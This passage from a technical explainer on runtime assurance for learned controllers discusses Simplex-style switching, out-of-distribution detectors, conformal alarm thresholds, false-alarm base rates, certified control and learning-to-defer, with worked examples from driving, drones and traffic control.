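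The switch decides on a takeover by comparing the immediate rewards of the two controllers, which a neural network estimates from earlier simulations. It decides on a return using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures over the next three stretches of road, with random weather, traffic and faults. The search explores the more promising choices in greater depth, then picks the one with the highest expected total reward. A separate rule forbids returns at junctions, on roundabouts and during lane changes.

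Dynamic Simplex was compared with a permanent takeover and with a short-sighted switch that used immediate rewards to decide when to switch in either direction. Each drove around each of four tracks 30 times in a driving simulator. Dynamic Simplex was faster than the permanent takeover with both permanent and temporary camera faults. With temporary faults, the short-sighted switch was faster than Dynamic Simplex on two tracks, but it much more often failed to finish.

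The evidence on safety is less clear. Luo and colleagues credit Dynamic Simplex with the fewest infractions, but they also describe the permanent takeover as the safest of the three. Their score combines the share of the route completed with the absence of collisions, and Dynamic Simplex had a median of 1, the best possible, on every track. However, a median of 1 over 30 runs still allows a collision or an unfinished route in up to 14 of them.

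They also varied how many futures the planner simulated:

| Simulated futures per decision | Planning time | Average trip | Average safety score | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 s | 235 s | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 0.94 s | 197 s | 1 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.64 s | 232 s | 1 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 231 s | 1 | 3.3 |

More planning reduced the number of switches, and the average score reached 1 at 500 futures. The trips did not keep getting faster, perhaps because slower decisions delay the return or because the differences are partly chance. A car at 20 m/s travels 19 metres in 0.94 seconds, so this planner would be far too slow for a takeover.

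Luo and colleagues say that their approach isn't verifiable. Its safety controller was the simulator's autopilot, which sometimes failed on its own, so the design relied on the weak version of coverage. If the performance controller is driving too fast for the safety controller to handle, the switch first slows the car. The takeover condition would have prevented the car from ever reaching such a speed.

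### What lapses if the model or the state estimate is wrong

Each of the guarantees above depends on the model, the measurements or both, and they fail in different ways:

- **Recoverable region.** If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, as on the icy road, the switch treats states as recoverable that are not. A Lyapunov function or barrier certificate calculated for the wrong brakes has the same fault.
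- **One-cycle margin.** The 27.8 metres assume a cycle of 0.1 seconds. If one cycle takes 0.2 seconds, the car may need 30.6 metres.
- **State estimate.** If the sensors overstate the gap by 3 metres, the safety controller takes over at a true gap of 24.8 metres at best, and the car can no longer stop in time.
- **Reachable sets.** The boxes contain the car's real path only if every error stays within its bounds. They contain the other cars' paths only if those cars behave as predicted, and a sudden swerve breaks that assumption.
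- **Stored plan.** The switch checked the stored plan with the same model as the new one. An error that makes it accept an unsafe new plan may therefore have made the backup unsafe too.
- **Dwell time.** If the number 2 in both matrices were really 3, a wait of six steps would no longer be enough, and the error could grow by 70% per round.
- **Return.** A wrong forecast leads to more takeovers, which costs only performance as long as the takeover condition is correct. Dynamic Simplex has no proven takeover condition, so a wrong forecast there can cause a collision.

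## Recognising a situation seen for the first time

A takeover condition is only as reliable as its model and measurements, which are most likely to be wrong in a novel situation. Many designs therefore add a novelty detector, a program that raises an alarm when the current sensor data differs too much from the system's training data. Researchers call such unfamiliar data "out-of-distribution". If the system hands over control at every alarm, and only then, it may do so unnecessarily in an unfamiliar but safe situation and fail to do so in a familiar but unsafe one.

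### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

An unfamiliar input, a perception error, an incompetent controller and a dangerous situation often come together, but each can occur without the other three:

- A lorry has a forest painted on its side, unlike anything in the training data. The car's perception software still measures the distance correctly, the performance controller keeps well back, and the road is calm. Only the input is unfamiliar.
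- On a street the car knows well, the software places a parked van two metres from its true position, behind a crash barrier. This is a perception error, but the van is irrelevant to anything the car might do.
- In an ordinary, empty car park, the performance controller edges back and forth between two free spaces and never parks. It is incompetent at this task, although it perceives everything correctly and has nothing to hit.
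- In normal traffic, the car ahead brakes hard. The software measures this correctly and the performance controller responds well, but the situation is dangerous because a small mistake would cause a crash.

A novelty detector should respond to the painted lorry, where no takeover is needed, and to none of the others. It is useful only because unfamiliar inputs often cause other problems. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network trained on images from clear mornings uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. In each of 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

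Sinha and colleagues distinguish perception errors from unfamiliar inputs. They define a "perception fault" as an error larger than a tolerance the engineers choose, and they treat the novelty score only as a clue that such a fault may have occurred. A small tolerance makes the aircraft stop using its camera often, while a large one makes it drive cautiously all the time, because it must stay safe despite any error within the tolerance.

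### How a detector scores an input

Some detectors measure distance. They describe each image by a list of features, which may be simple quantities such as brightness and contrast or values taken from inside a neural network, and calculate how far this list lies from the training data. The calculation should allow for features that vary together. Suppose brightness x and contrast y both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling, and their correlation ρ is 0.9, so bright images nearly always have high contrast. The Mahalanobis distance from the average is then

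√((x² − 2ρxy + y²)/(1 − ρ²)).

An image with x = 2 and y = 2 has a distance of 2.1. An image with x = 2 and y = −2, which might show sunlit fog, has a distance of 8.9, although both images are the same straight-line distance from the average. A detector of this kind misses any change that doesn't affect its features. For instance, if none of them depends on the road surface, ice has no effect on the score.

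Other detectors use the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained on familiar images usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the copy can serve as the score. But some unfamiliar images are easy to rebuild. Thick fog can turn the whole image a uniform grey, which the autoencoder may copy almost perfectly even if the training data contained no fog.

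An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. On a familiar image, five networks might estimate the gap to the next car as 41, 40, 42, 40 and 41 metres. On an unfamiliar one, they might estimate 25, 60, 38, 71 and 44 metres. The standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 18 metres, and the detector uses it as the score. Agreement is weaker evidence that an image is familiar than disagreement is that it is unfamiliar, because the networks share their training data and may share a mistake, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computing as a single network.

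A detector can also compare predictions with what happens next. Full braking at 8 m/s² should slow the car from the earlier examples by 0.8 m/s in a cycle of 0.1 seconds. If the speed falls by only 0.2 m/s, the road is probably icy. This method responds to the loss of grip itself, so it works even if the ice is invisible. However, it can't detect the ice until the car brakes harder than the ice allows. Under gentle braking at 1 m/s², the car behaves just as it would on a dry road. If the switch triggers hard braking only when the gap is down to 25.5 metres, the detector detects the ice too late, because the car then needs 100 metres to stop.

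### What a conformal threshold promises

Engineers can use conformal prediction to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Suppose they collect the scores of 999 familiar frames that they did not use for training. For each new frame, the monitor counts how many of these scores are at least as high as the new one, and it raises an alarm if there are 49 or fewer. If the new frame is also familiar, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so the chance that it ranks in the top 50 and causes a false alarm is at most 5%.

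The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is. The method is therefore widely applicable, but the guaranteed false-alarm rate is little evidence that the monitor can detect novel frames. If the score were a random number, the monitor would still keep its false-alarm rate at 5%, but it would detect only 5% of novel frames.

For safety, missed faults usually matter more than false alarms. Sinha and colleagues therefore compare each new score with scores recorded when perception had really failed. Suppose they have 99 such faults and set a tolerance δ of 5%. Ties aside, the monitor then stays silent only if at least 95 of the 99 faults had a higher score than the present frame. For N recorded faults, they prove that the probability of missing a fault is at most

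δ + 1/(N + 1),

which is 6% in this example. If engineers want the total to be 5%, they need at least 20 recorded faults, and for 1% they need at least 100. With fewer, the method can keep its promise only by raising an alarm all the time.

Successive camera frames are almost identical, so 1,000 frames from one drive are not 1,000 independent examples. Sinha and colleagues solve this by using only the first frame with a fault from each run in which perception fails, since separate runs can be independent. Detecting the first fault is enough because the fallback then stays in control for the rest of the run.

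#### When the promise lapses

The ranking argument assumes that the new data and the calibration data are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change in the weather breaks this assumption. Sinha and colleagues account for such changes by adding a third term to their bound, the total variation distance. This is the most that any event's probability differs between the old and new conditions. If all the recorded faults came from rain but snow causes 30% of the faults in service, the distance is 0.3, and the bound rises from 6% to 36%.

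Engineers could do this calculation for snow, which they know about, but they have no value to put in for a kind of fault that nobody has foreseen. Sinha and colleagues note that the term can't be tightly limited without further assumptions. The controller also influences which situations the machine gets into, so changing the controller can break exchangeability too. Sinha and colleagues therefore collect the calibration data with the controller they intend to use, while a supervisor that knows the true position triggers the fallback as soon as a fault occurs.

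Even if the data are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose rain causes 90% of faults and snow causes the other 10%. A monitor that catches every fault caused by rain but misses half of those caused by snow still misses only 5% of faults overall, as guaranteed.

In a 2026 research agenda that followed a seminar at Shonan in Japan, Zheng and colleagues distinguish between a monitor's logic and its numerical thresholds. Engineers can verify the logic against a formal specification, but they often have to find the thresholds by testing. Zheng and colleagues insist that a threshold found this way is empirical evidence and not a formal guarantee. For example, the rule "take over if the gap is less than 27.8 metres" follows from a stated braking rate and cycle time, whereas "take over if the novelty score exceeds 0.7" is based on the results of a set of test drives. A conformal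 threshold falls between the two, because it is backed by a theorem, but the theorem's main assumption is about future data.

Zheng and colleagues add that a change in the data may invalidate the calibration without doing any immediate harm. A car may drive faultlessly in the first snow of winter even though its threshold is no longer statistically valid. The absence of an alarm is then no longer good evidence that the car is safe. They suggest that as uncertainty grows, the system should first narrow the operating limits, then block individual commands, and finally trigger a takeover. The agenda reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well these stages would work with a badly calibrated score.

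### Whether a detector can learn to recognise novelty

A detector normally learns from familiar data alone, because nobody can collect examples of everything unforeseen. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) examines when this can work. It uses learning theory's standard definition, "probably approximately correct" learning, under which a detector is learnable if enough training examples will very probably bring it as close as desired to the best one available.

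A simple example shows why this can be impossible. Suppose a detector receives a single number, and familiar inputs produce values spread evenly between 4 and 6. Half of all future inputs will be novel, and their values might all lie between 4 and 5, or all between 5 and 6. In either case, the best detector raises an alarm throughout the novel range and is wrong 25% of the time, because half of the familiar inputs also fall in that range. But the training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are the same in both cases. Any rule the detector learns, however much training data it has, will be wrong at least 50% of the time in one of the two cases.

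Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, give an extended account of the theory. They identify a necessary condition for such detection to be learnable and use it to prove several impossibility theorems. Ordinary learning theory offers guarantees that hold for any data distribution, but they show that no such guarantee exists for novelty detection. Success depends on which kinds of novelty are possible and which detectors the algorithm can choose from. They also point out that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, and the 2022 paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical scenarios.

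Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learning, where a single number of examples is enough in every case, from non-uniform learning, where the number may vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and Garov and Chaudhuri provide algorithms for every case they find learnable.

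This is an improvement, but it may not help an engineer who has to certify a switch. If the number of examples needed depends on the case, the engineer cannot tell whether the training set is large enough without knowing something about the possible novelties. In the example with values between 4 and 6, even the weaker requirement cannot be met, because the training data never differs between the two cases. Theory therefore rules out a general claim that a detector trained on enough ordinary driving will recognise every new situation, though it leaves open the possibility of good detectors for particular kinds of novelty, such as rain on the camera.

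### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector recognises 95% of novel frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. If one frame in 10,000 is novel, the probability that a given alarm is real is

(0.0001 × 0.95)/(0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0019,

or about 0.2%. More than 500 alarms occur for each one that is real. How often novelty occurs is itself hard to estimate, as the Good–Turing calculation showed, but a moderate error in that figure would not change the picture. If novelty were ten times as common, still only about 2% of alarms would be real.

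At 10 frames a second, the camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour. If the frames are independent, the detector raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds, and between three and four real ones. A switch that responded to every alarm would hardly ever leave the performance controller in charge. If a lorry is close behind, the false alarms could do more harm than the unfamiliar situations.

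Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01%, without losing any detections, for half of the alarms to be real. Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 hours would require a rate of about 3 per 100 million frames. Setting a conformal threshold for that rate requires about 36 million calibration frames, which would have to be exchangeable with the new frames.

Real frames are not independent, so false alarms cluster. A low sun might trigger the detector for five seconds, or 50 frames. If all the false alarms came in runs of that length, the 1,800 an hour would form 36 episodes, which is better but still more than one every two minutes. Novel frames cluster too. One novel frame in 10,000 might mean a single five-second event every 14 hours. The 95% detection rate is also a poor guide to the chance of missing such an event completely, because a detector that misses the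 novelty in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

#### Averaging over time

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious frames in a row. If frames are independent and the monitor requires five, the probability of a false alarm falls from 0.05 to 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. That is roughly one false alarm every 90 hours.

The gain is much smaller when frames are correlated. Suppose that false alarms still affect 5% of frames, but that each one has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. A false alarm then starts in 0.5% of frames, and 0.9⁴, or 66%, of them last for at least five frames. The monitor triggers about 118 needless takeovers an hour, roughly 10,000 times as many as it would if frames were independent. Engineers therefore have to measure how long false alarms last as well as how often they occur.

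Waiting also delays real alarms and loses some of them. With independent frames, the chance that the first five novel frames all raise an alarm is 0.95⁵, or 77%. An event that lasts only three frames cannot trigger a takeover. The fifth frame arrives 0.4 seconds after the first, and in that time a car at 20 m/s travels 8 metres. If the alarm was the only reason to brake and the car needed all 25 metres to stop, it hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s, or 41 km/h.

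A cumulative sum responds faster to strong evidence that a situation is new. In each frame, the monitor subtracts a reference value from the score and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. If the reference value is 1 and a takeover occurs when the total reaches 5, a score of 6 triggers a takeover at once, while a score of 2 has to persist for five frames. However, a single glitch with a high score also triggers a takeover at once.

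### Takeovers that don't depend on recognising novelty

A switch can sometimes handle a novel situation without recognising it as novel. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), the takeover depends on the state of the machine. Both controllers run on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, software that prevents a fault or an attack on one side from spreading to the other. The neural network runs on the side with ordinary software, and the monitor, the safety controller and the connection to the motors are on the protected side.

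The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright. The monitor combines two angles and their rates of change into an "instability index", which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the safety controller is expected to recover. The safety controller takes over at 1 and returns control at 0.1. In one test, somebody pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, and the safety controller restored its balance. The monitor did not need to check whether the push was unlike those in training.

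The monitor also checks whether the network's output arrives on time. In 10,000 samples, the longest delay was 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control period. To save time, Nesti and colleagues left out the one-step-ahead prediction that a strict guarantee requires. They relied instead on the cautious estimate of the region, and warn other designers to take the omission into account.

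The second machine is a rover that drives along a corridor at up to about 3 m/s. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the protected side uses lidar distances to limit its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then to stop it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar period of 100 milliseconds. The monitor needed only the distance to the box, so it didn't matter whether the network had encountered a thrown box before.

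In another test, Nesti and colleagues simulated an attack by doubling the speeds the network commanded. The rover began to weave, and they suggest this was probably because the network had never driven that fast. No component detected that the situation was new, and they leave novelty detection to future work. The speed limits still took effect whenever the rover came too close to a wall, and it reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. The researchers recorded no missed obstacles or false alarms, but they describe individual demonstrations rather than collision rates. The delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues also bases its takeovers on position and heading, so neither of these 2026 experiments on real machines tests a novelty detector.

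State-based takeovers work in these cases because the protected side's measurements are reliable and the new situation doesn't change how the machine responds to the safety controller. The rover's lidar measures the distance to the box correctly, but fog could make that measurement wrong, and a slippery floor could lengthen the stopping distance.

#### Forecasting incompetence

In *RADICS*, Wheatman, Chen and colleagues (2021) monitor the performance controller's competence directly. Their learned controller operates the traffic lights in a simulated grid of two streets crossing two others. They trained it with 500 vehicles an hour entering from each of eight roads. The safety controller is a simple timer. One monitor measures the average speed of all cars and triggers a takeover if it falls below 4 m/s. A second monitor runs a simulation every 10 seconds to predict the average speed over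 the next 100 seconds, and triggers a takeover if the prediction is below the same threshold.

For five minutes, the researchers reduced the traffic on seven of the eight roads to 100 vehicles an hour. The learned controller handled the lighter traffic badly, although they had expected removing cars to cause no trouble. The table gives average speeds in metres per second.

| Controller | Training traffic, before | Lighter traffic | Training traffic, after |
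|---|---|---|---|
| Timer alone | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 |
| Learned controller alone | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 |
| Both controllers, speed monitor only | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 |
| Both controllers, speed monitor and forecast | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 |

The forecast led to an earlier takeover and better results than the speed monitor alone, although the timer would still have been faster during the lighter traffic. An engineer might not have considered lighter traffic novel. The forecast predicts whether the learned controller will perform badly under present conditions, which is more relevant than whether those conditions are new.

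This is one simulation of a scenario that Wheatman and colleagues chose because the learned controller failed in it, and they say they had not trained the controller enough. The forecast also requires a simulator that stays accurate in the new situation. They limit the method to systems in which no single decision can cause a total failure, which they note probably excludes self-driving cars.

### Keeping a fallback within reach

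The taxiing aircraft has only its camera to estimate its position on the runway, so its switch has to detect when that estimate fails. But an alarm is of little use if the aircraft can no longer reach safety without the camera. Sinha and colleagues therefore change how the machine behaves before any alarm occurs.

The method assumes that a few measurements, such as speed, stay accurate even when the camera estimate is useless. A "recovery set" is a set of states in which the machine can remain safe using only these measurements. A drone's recovery set might include every state in which it is standing still on suitable ground. In each cycle, the controller calculates two plans. One continues the task, and the other reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps without using the camera. Both plans must begin with the same command, so if the alarm comes in the next cycle, the drone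 has already carried out the first step of a fallback plan that it can complete.

As in Black-Box Simplex, the machine always has a stored plan to fall back on. The proof requires the alarm to come no later than the first perception fault, because the machine's last plan must start from an estimate within the tolerance. The machine is then safe as long as the fallback measurements are accurate and disturbances stay within their bounds. If the monitor may miss some faults, the conformal bound on missed faults also limits the probability that the whole system becomes unsafe.

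In one simulation, a drone was landing by camera when the camera estimate failed. An ordinary controller that assumed reliable perception crashed, while the new design aborted the landing and flew away. In another, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. With the new design, it slowed down and stayed within reach of safe ground on the near side until it found a fallback plan that would take it to the far side. When the controller looked for a fallback only after the failure, the drone came down on the road. Both simulations used a perfect fault detector, so they test the planning but not fault detection.

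The researchers then tested the calibrated alarm on the taxiing aircraft. They report that it maintained safety with a low rate of false alarms, and that calibration took orders of magnitude fewer examples than training the perception network. The method suits an operator who knows conditions will differ and can make trial runs first, for instance when an aircraft trained on American runways moves to Europe. It protects less against situations nobody expected, because the calibration data contain no similar faults.

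### Making the performance controller supply the evidence

In *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars*, Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues (2019) propose another approach, called certified control. The performance controller sends a certificate with each command, giving evidence that the next action is safe. A small, trusted program called an interlock checks the certificate, rather than interpreting the sensor data itself, and intervenes if the check fails. Producing a certificate is usually much harder than checking one, so the interlock can be simpler than the controller and easier to verify. Sha's sorting example relied on the same difference in difficulty.

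Suppose the braking car needs 30.8 metres of clear road. Its certificate might consist of lidar points from the road surface, each digitally signed by the sensor to prevent the performance controller from inventing points. The interlock would check that the signatures are valid, that the points are recent and lie on the ground, and that they cover the lane for 30.8 metres with no gap wide enough to hide an obstacle. Without the rule about gaps, a faulty controller could leave out the points that hit an obstacle.

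If a sofa is lying in the lane, it blocks the laser beams from reaching the road behind it, so the performance controller cannot assemble the required points and the car brakes. No component has to recognise the sofa or detect that sofas were absent from the training data. The interlock leaves the performance controller in charge only if the evidence is complete, whereas a novelty detector leaves it in charge unless it detects something unusual. The base-rate problem therefore takes another form, in which the number of needless takeovers depends on how often the controller fails to produce evidence on a clear road, for example because a wet surface reflects the laser beams away.

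Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for designing a system. Engineers may use a language model to generate a program, a specification or a translation between the two, but they should accept the output only with evidence that an independent checker can confirm. They then need to trust the specification and the checker, but not the model.

A certificate covers only the properties that engineers thought to require. On the icy road, the lidar points might correctly show that the next 30.8 metres are clear, and the interlock would approve a speed from which the car needs 100 metres to stop. Engineers could also require evidence of grip, but they would have to foresee that grip matters and find a sensor to measure it before the car brakes. If the certificate is missing, the interlock in this example brakes even when a lorry is close behind, because the certificate would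 not show whether braking is safer.

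## Choosing a controller in an unfamiliar situation

A novelty alarm indicates that the current situation is unlike the training data, but not which controller would handle it better. It is a reason to trust the performance controller less, and perhaps the safety controller too.

### Comparing two expected losses

Let x be everything the switch can observe, and let L_P and L_S be the harm that follows if the performance controller or the safety controller takes charge. The switch should choose the safety controller if

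E[L_S | x] < E[L_P | x].

Each side is an average over all the situations that would look like x to the switch.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 units when the performance controller is in charge, because the car hits something at full speed, and 40 units when the safety controller is in charge, because the car is already braking. Each takeover also adds a penalty of 0.1 units for delay. The probabilities in the table are assumptions too.

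| Situation | Performance controller fails | Safety controller fails | Expected loss, performance controller | Expected loss, safety controller | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving, no alarm | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1 | Performance |
| Alarm, empty road behind | 5% | 1% | 5 | 0.5 | Safety |
| Alarm, lorry close behind | 5% | 30% | 5 | 12.1 | Performance |
| Alarm, lorry close behind, position estimates jumping about | 20% | 30% | 20 | 12.1 | Safety |

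If the road behind is empty, the alarm is a good reason to brake. If a lorry is close behind, it is better to leave the performance controller in charge, even though the alarm and that controller's failure probability are the same. When that probability is 5%, the performance controller becomes the better choice once the safety controller's failure probability passes about 12%. If the performance controller's position estimates also become erratic, braking is better again despite the lorry.

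Engineers can't look these probabilities up, because their test drives supply failure rates for familiar situations and the alarm indicates an unfamiliar one. Most designs therefore use a fixed rule instead of the calculation.

### "When in doubt, use the safety controller"

*A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022) applies this rule to a simulated car that turns left across the path of an oncoming car. A neural network controls the throttle. The safety controller performs an emergency stop when the switch predicts a collision where the two paths cross. If the state is completely unfamiliar to the network, the switch "will simply select" the safety controller's action. The rule is sound if four premises hold, but each can fail.

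#### The novel feature does not affect the safety controller

Suppose a car tows a heavy trailer for the first time. Its movements no longer match the model, so the monitor raises an alarm. But the proof for the braking controller also assumed no trailer, and hard braking could now make the trailer swing round. The performance controller may be equally unsuited to towing, but it may not need to brake hard.

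One argument for the premise is that a safety controller depends on very little. The braking controller needs a distance, a braking rate and a delay, and most strange sights on a road change none of these. Engineers can list its assumptions and monitor each one, which they can't do for a neural network. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) are more cautious in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*. They expect that simpler, more defensive perception could make up for some of the main system's weaknesses, but that its false alarms could create new hazards. So they don't assume that a safety channel can overcome all of the main channel's limits.

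#### The machine can still recover

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) detects an unfamiliar object 45 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 56 metres, so the safety controller can't prevent a collision by braking. Moving 3 metres sideways with the same acceleration takes about 1.2 seconds, or 37 metres, so a controller that swerves into an empty lane can still avoid the object.

A switch that enforces a correct takeover condition keeps the car out of such states, unless the object appears suddenly. Even then, braking has an advantage over swerving, because this car would hit the object at about 13 m/s, with a fifth of its original kinetic energy, whereas a failed swerve could end in a collision at nearly full speed.

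#### The safety controller's failures are milder

In an unfamiliar situation, switching to the safety controller can be more dangerous than leaving the performance controller in charge. For example, if a delivery drone encounters a strange banner above a crowd, the performance controller may misread the banner and send the drone a few metres off course, but the safety controller would land the drone straight down and hurt people in the crowd.

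For most vehicles the premise is still reasonable, because a slower vehicle does less damage and gives other people more time to react. It is weaker for machines that have to keep working to be safe. The artificial pancreas described earlier can safely turn off its pump for a few minutes but not for a day.

#### Stopping is safe here

Törngren and colleagues point out that stopping can be very risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. Stopping has also caused harm in real use. Boats have the same problem. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) showed people 40 harbour scenes with hazards such as a fire or a person in the water. At least 11 people judged each scene, and an action counted as acceptable if 60% of them approved of it. Staying in place was acceptable in only 45% of the scenes.

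Engineers can mark many bad stopping places, such as tunnels and level crossings, on a map in advance. The safety channel that Törngren and colleagues propose can pull over as well as stop, so it needs some limited driving ability, which gives engineers more to verify.

#### The best case for the rule

Applying the rule doesn't require estimating probabilities. If the four premises hold, the safety controller causes little more than delay, while the harm the performance controller might do has no known limit. Choosing the safety controller then gives the best worst case. The rule is also easy to verify, and other road users can learn what to expect.

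This argument is convincing only where its premises hold, but engineers can often work out in advance where they won't. A sensible version of the rule would use the safety controller by default and make exceptions for conditions the switch can measure reliably, such as a lorry close behind or rails under the car.

### When no switch can choose correctly

Suppose a car's sensors detect thick smoke in a tunnel. The performance controller would drive on and the safety controller would stop. The car has to stop if the fire is ahead, but drive on if the fire is behind and spreading towards it. If every measurement is the same in both cases, a switch with a fixed rule makes the same choice in both, so it is wrong in one.

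Choosing at random doesn't help. Let π be the probability that the fire is ahead, and r the probability that the switch stops the car. The probability of a wrong choice is

π(1 − r) + (1 − π)r.

This expression is smallest when r is 0 or 1, so it can't fall below the smaller of π and 1 − π. If the fire is ahead in 70% of such cases, always stopping is wrong in 30% of them, and tossing a coin is wrong in 50%.

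The choice that is wrong less often may still do more harm. Suppose stopping is wrong 30% of the time and does 100 units of harm when it is wrong, while driving on is wrong 70% of the time and does 20. Always stopping then does 0.3 × 100 = 30 units of harm on average, and always driving on does 0.7 × 20 = 14, so driving on is the better rule even though it is wrong more often.

The minimum error rate is lower if the measurements differ somewhat between the two cases. For two equally likely cases, it is (1 − D)/2, where D is the total variation distance between the measurements expected in each. The error rate is therefore at least 50% if D is 0 and at least 20% if D is 0.6.

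More training data or a larger network can't reduce the error below this limit, because the limit depends only on what the switch can measure. Adding a sensor might lower the limit. The weak version of the coverage assumption holds in the tunnel because, wherever the fire is, one of the controllers is safe. But the car can still be lost, because the available measurements don't determine which controller is safe. The argument doesn't show how common such cases are.

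### Slowing down to find out more

The best reply to the tunnel argument is that a car usually has more than two options. It might slow to walking pace and measure whether the air is getting hotter. This works if slowing down is safe wherever the fire is, and if the car finds out while it can still either stop or drive on.

Slowing down gives the braking car about one more second to decide and a much closer view of what is ahead. The car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an unfamiliar shape 60 metres away, which could be an empty bag or a lump of concrete. A lorry follows at a distance that allows gentle braking at 2 m/s² but makes full braking at 8 m/s² risky. If the car holds its speed, it must decide whether to brake fully after 1.75 seconds, when the shape is 25 metres away. If it brakes gently, it can wait 2.7 seconds, until the shape is only 13 metres away. Gentle braking also gives the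 lorry time to slow down.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a monitor to predict whether each command would keep the vehicle safe and its mission achievable. If not, a fallback keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down, so that it may still complete the mission. The monitored planner is rule-based so far, so we don't yet know how well this works with a learned one.

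Sometimes no third option exists. The shape may be only 25 metres away when the car detects it. Slowing down may itself be dangerous, as it is for an aircraft close to its stalling speed or a car on a railway crossing. And if no sensor can distinguish the bag from the concrete, even at close range, waiting only leaves the car less room to react.

### Learning the choice from data

Engineers can also train the switch to make the choice. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, study a program that classifies cases, such as chest X-rays, and can pass any of them to an expert. They train a classifier h together with a "rejector" r, which decides who answers. If y is the correct answer and m is the expert's, the aim is to minimise

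E[ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1}].

The terms ℓ and ℓ_exp are the losses for the classifier's answer and the expert's. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so only the chosen answer's loss counts.

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) proves that, when all errors are equally bad, the best rejector passes a case to the expert exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. This is the same comparison of expected losses, with the performance controller as the classifier and the safety controller as the expert. The paper also describes a version with a fixed penalty for consulting the expert, like the 0.1 units for each takeover in the table above.

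Mozannar and Sontag recommend training the classifier and the rejector together. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the classifier can only separate cases with a straight line. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and probably fits neither. When the two are trained together, the rejector sends the larger group to the expert, and the classifier is fitted mainly to the smaller one. A performance controller trained like this would specialise in situations that the safety controller handles badly, so the two would fail together less often. But it would get worse in all other situations, so a wrong choice by the switch would be more dangerous.

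The method assumes that training cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as future cases, and that each comes with the expert's decision. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their training loss is "consistent", meaning that the rule that minimises it, out of all possible rules, is also the best rule for the original problem. But this result applies only to the distribution that supplied the data. In a situation unlike any in the data, the rejector still produces an answer, with no guarantee that it is a good one.

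Choosing between controllers adds two difficulties. The program and the expert can both examine the same X-ray, but a car can't both brake and drive on, so engineers have to simulate at least one of the outcomes. The choice also affects which situation comes next, whereas one X-ray doesn't affect the next patient's. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later work that relaxes some of the assumptions by allowing for experts that vary and time series whose behaviour changes. A learner can get some data about new conditions if the change is gradual, but it has none when it meets a situation for the first time.

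#### Rules written from test results

Engineers can instead write the selection rule by hand, after testing where each controller does well. The scenario-based hybrids in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* work this way. The table compares them with the benchmark's random and averaged hybrids. It shows how many of 120 attempts to find a violation of the hard safety requirement succeeded, so lower is better. Four falsification tools made 30 attempts each.

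| Controller | Cruise control | Engine fuel control | Chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional controller alone | 21 | 20 | 118 |
| Learned controller alone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid, chosen by scenario | 13 | 0 | 25 |
| Hybrid, random every 0.1 s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid, random every 1 s | 5 | 59 | 90 |
| Hybrid, average of both commands | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The earlier statement that every hybrid passed this benchmark is true only of a fourth system, a water tank. In the cruise control and the reactor, choosing a controller by scenario led to more violations than using the learned controller alone. The researchers still recommend this method because they also consider measures such as average error.

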